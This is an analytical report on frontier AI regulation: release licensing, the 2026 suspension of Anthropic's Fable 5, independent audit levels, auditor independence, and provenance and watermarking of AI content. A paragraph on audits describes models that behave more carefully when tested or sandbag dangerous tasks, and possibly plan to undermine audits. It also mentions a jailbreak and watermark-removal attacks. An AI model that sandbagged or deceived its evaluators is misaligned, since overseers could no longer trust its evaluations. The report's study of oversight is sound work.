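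In the European Union, a provider does not need a licence to put a model on the market, and the model stays there unless the European Commission intervenes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to require a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before acting, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses to comply faces the fines described in the last section.

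The US executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary review before release. The government would receive covered models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). A classified threshold determines which models count, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order encourages developers to give early access but does not require it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it explicitly states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The administration reportedly finished it in early August but kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the question of which models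 the framework covers as unanswered.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the only flaws it had seen found by this method were minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government has not published the order or its evidence, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account.

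The order probably rested on export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this with chips bound for China, but never so broadly. On 30 June it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

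The June order was legally a licence requirement, but an unusual one, because it controlled foreigners' access to two named models that were already on sale rather than release in general. No licence was in place during the 18 days, so the order worked as a ban, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) classifies it as one.

It may also have changed the meaning of the voluntary review. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the review is now voluntary in name only. Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes the result as de facto licensing. OpenAI did wait when the government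 asked, but that it did so out of fear is an inference. The executive order alone is not a licence. Combined with a credible threat of export controls, it can work like one, but without published criteria or a clear route of appeal.

### Does the argument for licensing hold?

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting because the United States already regulates many products that broadly affect health and safety before they reach the public. For frontier AI, the argument holds only if some harms cannot be undone after release, liability for damage deters too little, and a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one beforehand.

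The first premise is clearly true of models that people can download. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make it work. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted them on several websites. No regulator could have recalled those copies. A developer can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but by then an attacker may already have used it to steal data or obtain instructions for a weapon. The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for downloadable models, models vulnerable to theft, and capabilities that could cause a disaster within days.

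The second premise depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage:

expected damage to society = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

greatest expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

The company can lose no more than it is worth, so liability gives it a reason to spend up to $10 million on preventing the accident, although society would gain from spending ten times as much. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, if insurers were willing to cover such a disaster. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Competition makes these problems worse, according to *Certified Safe*, because rivals save time by neglecting safety while the risk falls on everyone. These problems are less severe for the accident at the hospital, where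 the victims are few and know whose model was involved, so ordinary liability can deter much of that kind of harm.

The third premise is the weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a federal plan from OpenAI because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and that many safety practices are still new. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it spend thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none found a method that defeated them broadly. The US government ordered the model's suspension three days after the launch. Either the testing had missed something serious, or officials overreacted to something minor. In both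 cases, the testing had not settled whether the model was safe enough to sell.

An unreliable test can still be worth using if the harm it prevents is large enough. If 105 models apply for a licence and five are dangerous, a test might catch four of the five but also wrongly stop ten of the 100 safe ones. The regulator would then prevent four disasters and cause ten needless delays, which is worthwhile if the average disaster does more than 2.5 times as much harm as the average delay. A possible pandemic easily meets that condition if the delay is a few weeks. The case for the test is weaker if regulators hold safe models back for years, or if customers stop taking precautions because the fifth dangerous model has official approval.

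A regulator could still license a model without certifying that it is safe. Schuett and colleagues assume that it is easier for a regulator to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. The regulator can check that Calder protects its weights, has run the tests it promised and can shut the model down. A licence that required these measures, as well as tests for a few severe dangers, would rest on better evidence than one that certified the model as safe in general. Independent audits could supply part of that evidence.

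### Entrants, capture and models beyond reach

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. Large developers can afford lawyers and long reviews, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for approval. Belfield argues that only five to ten companies can train frontier models, that each does so at most once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of a training run. This argument holds if the threshold stays near the frontier. By Erben and colleagues' estimate, a run at ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may cost only about $7 million, so much smaller firms would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, but raising the threshold would help more of them at less expense.

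Companies might also capture their regulator, which would depend on them for information and perhaps for staff. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials' roles regularly, getting independent expert advice and making former officials wait before they can work for the companies they regulated. These measures would help, but the companies would still know far more about their models than the officials do.

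Licensing also carries a risk of political control. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration with secret criteria could delay a company it dislikes and approve a competitor. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and Just Security reports speculation that the June order singled the company out. No public evidence establishes that motive, but the order's secrecy makes it impossible to rule out. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder to hide.

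A regulator can refuse permission to release an open-weight model, but once the weights are public, anyone can download and run it, and the regulator has nothing to suspend. Better procedure can't remove this limit. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest holding back potentially dangerous models until developers can show that release is safe. This would have a real drawback, because open models let academics study the technology and hold its makers to account. ControlAI's application licence would also cover people who modify a licensed model, but regulators could not enforce it against an anonymous user in another country. Nor can a national licence control weights that a foreign developer publishes abroad.

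A developer might also relocate to avoid the licence. Moving would help less with a release licence than with a training licence, because the company would still need permission to sell in the market it left. Belfield would respond by controlling chips, since many steps in their supply chain depend on only one to three companies. States without adequate regulation could lose access to them. This would require the countries that supply the chips to cooperate, and it would be less effective if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

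### Permission first, or a power to stop?

Governments can block dangerous models without requiring permission for every release. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that takes this approach. Developers would test their models and submit to regular outside evaluation. The government could stop a model only if officials could foresee a catastrophe in the near future. A catastrophe would mean over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion, thresholds like those in Illinois. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

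This bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a licence would put it on the developer. The bill therefore protects companies from orders like the one in June, which may be why a company that received such an order proposed it. But officials would have to gather evidence about a model they did not build and then win in court, possibly after someone had published the weights. The bill's outside evaluators would help, since they would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. A short compulsory waiting period would help more. Officials would have a fixed number of days to object, as they did under the drug law of 1938, and the developer could proceed if they did not.

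The case for requiring permission is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a mistaken release cannot be undone. Congress has not enacted such a requirement. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam reported in November 2026 that several bipartisan bills would require evaluations before deployment or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but that none had become law.

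## What does an independent audit check, and who checks the auditor?

A regulator deciding on a licence, or an attorney general checking a disclosure, needs evidence that does not come from the developer alone, and audits could supply it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a plan for auditing frontier developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In January 2026, they knew of only a few reviews that reached even the plan's lowest grade.

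### A model, a company and a law

People use the word "audit" for several jobs. An evaluation tests a model, for example to see whether Calder's model can help a novice with dangerous biology. An audit of the company checks whether Calder manages its risks as it claims, including how it guards its weights, whether it ran the tests it promised, and who can stop a release. A compliance audit checks only whether Calder did what a particular law requires.

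Calder could pass one of these checks and fail another. Its model might do well in an evaluation while an engineer leaves its weights on an unprotected server. Calder might also pass a compliance audit with a dangerous model, if the law requires little more than publishing a safety framework and following it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Calder might run a public chatbot, a research model with fewer restrictions and a version tuned for one large customer. An auditor who saw only the chatbot would miss the two riskier systems. The chatbot can also change while its model stays the same, for instance when Calder connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when software splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless.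 And good protection on the public product doesn't help much if a thief can copy the weights from a training server. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They find that California's and New York's laws leave out the social harms, so a compliance audit under those laws would not cover them.

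### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send prompts and read the answers, with safety filters on or off | How this version behaved in these tests | Abilities that the prompts failed to draw out; other versions |
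| Model internals ("white-box") | Inspect the weights and the activity inside the network; retrain the model | Roughly the worst the model could do without safeguards | How staff and customers use it; models the auditor never saw |
| Training and computing records | Compare logs with the tests and training runs Calder reports | Whether Calder did the work it describes | Missing or forged records |
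| Staff interviews | Ask people in different teams how they make decisions | Whether staff follow the written rules | What staff don't know or won't admit |

"Gray-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access and lets the auditor see some of the model's internals. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send queries, often with no more access than an ordinary customer. System cards sometimes did not name the evaluators or explain their methods.

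Access to a model's internals is especially useful for finding out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Calder could give the auditor a version that tries to answer every request, and the auditor could train it further to see whether a dangerous ability appears. The auditor also needs records and interviews to learn which tests the staff left out, such as the one Calder skipped, because querying the model can't reveal this.

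Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access. Leaked weights would do far more damage than a leaked tax return, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. Companies planning a merger reduce a similar risk by using a "clean team", which may read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Calder could have auditors work on its premises, use monitored laptops, or split the most sensitive material among different people.

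The auditor also needs protection from Calder, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to pass the test. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that runs an evaluation inside a sealed part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far this has worked only for small models not used in any product.

### Four levels of confidence

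Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions; some internal documents | Possible now |
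| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some internals; test logs; safety documents; interviews across teams | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals; any system, record or employee | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As above, plus inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

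These figures are rough. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work but would benefit if more audits were done. The date for AAL-2 has passed, but it depended on companies and auditors first agreeing on standard methods and ways to protect secrets. The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

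To see how the levels differ, suppose Calder claims: "Our safeguards block dangerous biology requests."

At AAL-1, an auditor spends three weeks sending such requests to the model. With the filters off, the answers reveal what the model knows. With the filters on, they reveal how much of it a user could get. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 dangerous requests and the safeguards block every one. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a perfect result would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5 percent when

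p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 percent

So the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a thousand similar requests would get through. That may still be too many. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). A skilled attacker will also look for requests unlike the auditor's. The auditor can report that it found no reliable way past the safeguards in three weeks, but it has only Calder's word that customers get the same filters.

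At AAL-2, the auditor has several months and can check that the model on sale is the model under test, with help from statistical patterns in its answers. The auditor repeats some of Calder's biology tests, reads the results that Calder did not publish, and asks the safety team whether anyone overruled them before release. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting of favourable results. The auditor can then say that the safeguards work as described in the products examined, and that Calder followed its own release rule. But Calder could still be supplying one partner with an unfiltered version that the auditor didn't sample.

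An AAL-3 audit would cover that partner too. The auditor could examine every version, including those used only inside Calder, and would stay for years. Monitoring software would raise an alert when an engineer loosened the biology filter, and the certificate would lapse until someone had reviewed the change. The auditor could then say that every significant product and internal system at Calder has the safeguards. Most attempts at concealment would fail, though a company that secretly tampered with the monitoring software might still succeed.

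AAL-4 is for readers who would not trust Calder even then, such as a rival government that had signed a treaty. The chips would produce records that Calder could not secretly alter. Several audit teams, independent of one another, would make unannounced visits, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to employees who revealed hidden computing. The auditors could then rule out even a fairly small secret copy of the model running without safeguards, but they could not guarantee that nobody would invent a new way around the filter.

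### Why nobody can do the top two yet

The main obstacle to AAL-3 and AAL-4 is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can check a document that Calder hands over, but proving that Calder has no others is much harder. Some of the most serious acts also leave almost no trace. One person can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry the weights out of a building on a USB stick.

Computing records could narrow the gap. If an auditor knew how many chips Calder owned and could account for nearly all their working hours, any secret model would have to be small enough to need only the remaining hours. The auditor would need reliable proof of what each chip was doing, and researchers have not yet made such proofs practical for the largest models.

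Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often the evidence Calder most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer. They let Calder prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they currently take too much computation for routine use on frontier systems. A simpler method is to vet a few people very thoroughly and show them everything, though there are few candidates.

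The third difficulty is monitoring a company after the first audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors, who would work inside the company with at least as much access as its employees. American regulators already embed staff at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. Another option is a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. It could send auditors an agreed signal from a data centre without letting anyone send commands in.

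Embedded auditors need no new technology, so companies could begin with them while engineers work on the rest. They would bring a company closer to AAL-3, although years of sharing an office with its staff might make them less willing to criticise it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Most AI evaluators today are funded by a mix of charitable grants and payments from developers. Even those that take no money from Calder depend on its goodwill for access to the next model. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that give the developer influence over the scope and timing of the work and what they may publish.

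Financial auditing has struggled for decades with auditors who depend on a few large clients, and the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard are the usual warnings. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. Such a rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI, where there are few developers to audit. Brookings estimated that California's law covers only about five to eight companies. A firm that only audited frontier developers, and charged them all the same, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 percent of its fees, and 11 to keep each below 10 percent. It could stay under the limit by taking other work, such as testing smaller companies' AI products, but selling advice to the developers it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

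Many of the people who understand frontier models also have a financial conflict of interest, because they have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares, often in a form they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

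At a minimum, an auditor's fee should not depend on the result. AEF-1, the first standard for frontier AI evaluations, requires this, along with disclosure of financial ties. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still hope for another contract next year, so who chooses the auditor matters more.

The most relevant experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Later they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.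 The other plants kept the old system.

Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. This is good evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt an audit and that a regulator can reduce the problem. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial is weaker evidence about which changes a government could safely leave out.

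The Gujarat scheme carries over to AI only in part. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's. A second team could likewise repeat an AI evaluation, but no instrument can measure whether Calder's managers take safety seriously. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors, so the regulator could assign auditors at random. With a handful of AI developers and perhaps two or three teams competent in biological risk, random assignment would change little, and each newly assigned team would need months to learn how the company works. The parts most likely to transfer are paying auditors from a common fund and having someone else repeat a sample of their tests.

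Insurers might also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer loses money if an audit understates the risk. But some insurers are excluding AI harms from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to pay for information about losses it doesn't cover. A levy on all large developers, with an independent body choosing the auditors, would avoid that problem. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, but by the end of 2026 they want to see progress away from developers paying auditors directly, before the industry grows used to that arrangement.

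### An auditor of auditors

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest may do poor work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI, which would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who fall short. The government would have the final say over its standards. As a private organisation, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with frontier developers for staff.

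Inspectors could give a second auditor the same access and see whether that auditor reached the same conclusion, similar to the repeated measurements in Gujarat. If two competent teams often disagreed about the same evidence, the standards might be at fault rather than either team.

Auditors would first earn a general qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then add endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under a qualified lead auditor, who would take responsibility for the whole report. This would let university researchers join audits, and they are probably the largest group with the right skills and no stake in a developer.

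Oversight has not solved the problems of financial auditing. Conflicts of interest persisted after the post-Enron reforms, and many auditors still follow procedures closely but miss the larger problem. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI oversight body would face the same problems with a technology that changes much faster than accounting. Overly rigid standards would produce box-ticking, while loose ones would let developers shop for a lenient auditor. Developers or auditors could also gain influence over the body, so Brundage and colleagues propose filling much of its board with people from neither industry. The body would need legislation to give it real power. Until then, customers, investors and insurers could at least ask which standard an auditor had used.

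### What companies must do, and what they have promised

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Calder would have to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

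The act's final text, from the Illinois General Assembly, requires an audit only of the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor would have no duty to check whether Calder reported the hospital accident within 72 hours, except where Calder's own framework made promises about incidents. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole act, and the National Law Review gives a similar summary.

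The audit could be fairly thorough within that section. Calder must follow its framework as well as publish it, so the auditor has to find out what the company did. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Calder has to provide all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies. The same section permits only necessary redactions. An auditor could therefore check whether Calder had hidden an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. California's disclosure law has no procedure for checking this.

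The act is weaker on independence. It bars the auditor and Calder from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. But Calder chooses and pays the auditor and decides whom to hire next year, much as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The audit clause does not require accreditation or a waiting period for former employees. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no criteria for frontier AI that were both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed.

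Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act allows redactions even when officials ask for access, which makes it hard for them to judge the auditor's work. The lead auditor must sign the report, and it must list everyone involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used. These details give outside readers some basis for judging the audit.

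According to Levi and colleagues, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. Based on the estimates above, a thorough AAL-2 audit could cost at least as much as the first fine. An honest report could also expose a developer to penalties for breaking its own framework, so the law gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

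California has begun to regulate the auditors themselves. One of its two September laws, SB 813, creates the audit framework. The other, AB 1405, creates a registry of auditors, so officials at least know who is offering audits. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models are asked to get independent evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

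Other arrangements rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord. Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). The value of these promises will depend on who picks the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish an unwelcome finding.

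OpenAI said on 15 September that it was also working with Anthropic and Google on a body to write common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then decided to set up the body themselves. It was still a plan at the end of September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

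That last detail removes much of what makes FINRA credible. Brundage and colleagues also cite FINRA as a useful precedent, but as a private body that works with government authority. Without that authority, the companies would be writing the rules for their own conduct, and a member that disliked a decision might leave. The body could still help, because auditors badly need detailed standards and the developers know the technology best. But it would be more convincing if it drafted the standards and an independent board approved them.

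### Too few auditors and findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The authors think this workforce, with help from universities and security firms, could cover most developers at the lower levels but could not meet a sudden demand for the highest ones. If governments required thorough audits faster than auditors could train, the result would probably be thin reports from inexperienced auditors.

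Legal risk may keep the pool of auditors small. A small non-profit that criticises Calder's model could be sued over a fall in the company's value, and the defence might cost far more than the audit earned. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice. The protection would have to be narrow, or a harmful mistake could leave victims with nobody to sue.

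Even a good finding may soon be out of date. If Calder updates its model every month, it will have issued 11 more versions before the next yearly audit. A sensible timetable would match how quickly each thing changes. Auditors could review management and safety culture once or twice a year, return after a major release or accident, and use software to monitor the public product continuously. Each certificate would name the model version and settings it covers and would lapse when they changed materially. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should count as material. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, although its transparency reports must cover substantially modified models as well as new ones.

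A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. It might act more carefully than it would with a real customer, or perform below its ability on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is. Adding more test questions of the same kind would not help, but auditors can make tests resemble ordinary use, compare the results with records of real use, and look inside the model for signs that it is holding back. An auditor who can only send queries can do little more than the first of these, which strengthens the case for deeper access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from being able to make sophisticated plans to undermine an audit, and they expected that auditors would eventually have to guard against deception by the model as well as by the company.

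## Can the origin of AI models and AI-made content be certified?

An audit certificate covers a particular version of a model, so anyone who relies on it has to know that they are using that version. Similarly, newspaper readers need to know whether a picture came from an AI image generator, and the victim of a computer break-in may need to know whose AI agent did it. They all lack information about provenance, the verifiable origin and history of a thing.

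Content provenance covers whether an AI system made an image, recording or text, and which system it was. Model provenance covers the data, code and earlier models that went into a model. For an action, the relevant facts are which agent carried it out and who is responsible for that agent. Certification is most advanced for content, because the program that makes a picture can sign a record of its origin when it makes the picture. A model's record relies on the developer's account of months of work, and an agent may leave no usable record.

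### A signed record for a picture

Suppose someone asks an image generator made by Calder for a picture of a flooded bridge. The main open standard for recording where such a picture came from belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The explainer from C2PA describes a procedure that would run as follows:

1. Calder's software writes a manifest, a set of statements about the picture. They give the time of creation and the tool, and a field for the type of source identifies the picture as AI-made.
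2. The software calculates a hash, a short string derived from the picture's contents, and adds it to the manifest. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and finding a second picture with the same hash is practically impossible.
3. The software signs the manifest with a private key that only Calder holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. The software embeds the manifest in the image file, which then travels with its own record.
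5. A newspaper that receives the file recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, neither the picture nor the manifest has changed since Calder signed.

The newspaper still has to know that the key belongs to Calder, since a forger can create a key in seconds and claim any name. It therefore checks Calder's certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner, and makes sure that authority is on a list of trusted ones. Websites and signed PDF files rely on the same kind of certificate (C2PA, 2025). The weak point is whoever holds a trusted key. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken.

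How much of the record survives depends on what people do with the file.

| What happens to the picture | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Everything in the manifest |
| Someone edits it in a program that supports C2PA | The edit and the earlier history, under a new signature |
| Someone crops it in a program without C2PA support | Only that the picture no longer matches its manifest |
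| A website removes the metadata, or someone takes a screenshot | Nothing in the file, though a watermark may lead to a stored copy of the manifest |

The cropped picture can regain a valid record if someone later opens it in a program that supports C2PA and signs it again. The signer then vouches for the crop too, even though no program recorded it. If a designer pastes the bridge picture into a poster, later readers won't have the original file, so they can't recalculate its hash. The design program therefore checks the picture's manifest when the designer adds it and stores the result in the poster's manifest.

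C2PA uses what it calls soft bindings to recover a record that someone has removed. The developer keeps a copy of the record (the manifest) online and links it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a compact description of how the picture looks that still matches after small changes. Recovery works only as long as somebody maintains the online copy.

Even a perfect record proves only where a picture came from. A genuine, signed photograph of a flood can have a caption naming the wrong town, while an AI-made diagram of the same flood may be accurate. C2PA explicitly does not judge whether content is true. Its core standard also leaves out the identity of the picture's maker, which protects someone who films police violence but prevents a reader from judging that person's reliability. A missing record doesn't prove much either. The C2PA explainer answers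 "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, because adding them is optional and honest photographers often don't.

### Watermarks in the content itself

A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, sound or words, so it can remain when the metadata is gone. In text, the pattern is statistical. One well-known method uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary in half before each new token, with a different division each time. The model then leans towards tokens in the favoured half. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can repeat the divisions and count how many of the n tokens came from favoured halves:

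z = (favoured tokens − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

Ordinary text should score close to zero, because about half its tokens will be favoured by chance. Suppose a watermarked passage of 200 tokens contains 130 favoured ones. Its score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2, which ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 tries. A 20-token passage with the same proportion, 13 favoured tokens, scores only 1.3, and ordinary text does at least that well about 13 percent of the time. Short messages therefore can't carry a reliable watermark. Editing also weakens the signal. If an editor rewrites half of the longer passage, about 115 of its 200 tokens will still be favoured, a result that ordinary text would match about one time in 50. The model also has few chances to choose favoured tokens in passages that allow little choice of words, such as lists of names or standard legal clauses.

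To watermark pictures, developers usually train one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another to recognise those changes after someone has resized or compressed the file. Google's SynthID is the best-known family of watermarks. Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among the AI developers it has been working with (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

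Image watermarks usually survive ordinary handling, but a determined attacker can often defeat them. In a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7 percent of invisible watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Commercial watermarks may do better or worse than those used in the contest. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Union's code on marking AI content, that in most cases no single technique is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems at once. They consider text watermarks less dependable than the rest.

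Developers also have to decide who may use the detector. A public detector lets any reader check a suspicious picture, but it also lets attackers check whether they have removed the mark. The EU code accepts restrictions on text detectors because misleading results could confuse people without training. Journalists, researchers, police and other verified experts would keep their access.

### How often a flag is right

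Some detectors look for traces of AI generation in content that carries no mark. The EU code treats this forensic detection as optional, because it was not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the law's requirements. Even a good forensic detector can mislead when few of the images it examines are AI-generated.

Take a detector that catches 95 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If a share p of all images is AI-made, then:

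share of flags that are right = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

Suppose a photo agency runs 10,000 images through the detector, and 500 of them are AI-made. The detector correctly flags 475 of those and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 genuine photographs, so 83 percent of its flags are right. If only 100 of the images are AI-made, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 99, so just 49 percent of its flags are right. A photographer whose picture is flagged is then slightly more likely than not to be innocent, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

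The detector could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 genuine photographs, about one in 2,000, if 95 percent of its flags were to be correct at the lower rate. A watermark detector can reach that standard more easily because its developer can require a very strong pattern before it reports a match, but it finds only marked content. If 60 percent of the AI images in circulation came from systems that add a watermark, a detector that caught 95 percent of those would find 57 percent of all AI images. The agency can reasonably ask the photographer for the original file after a forensic flag, but it shouldn't dismiss anyone because of the flag.

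### Labelling law in Europe, China and California

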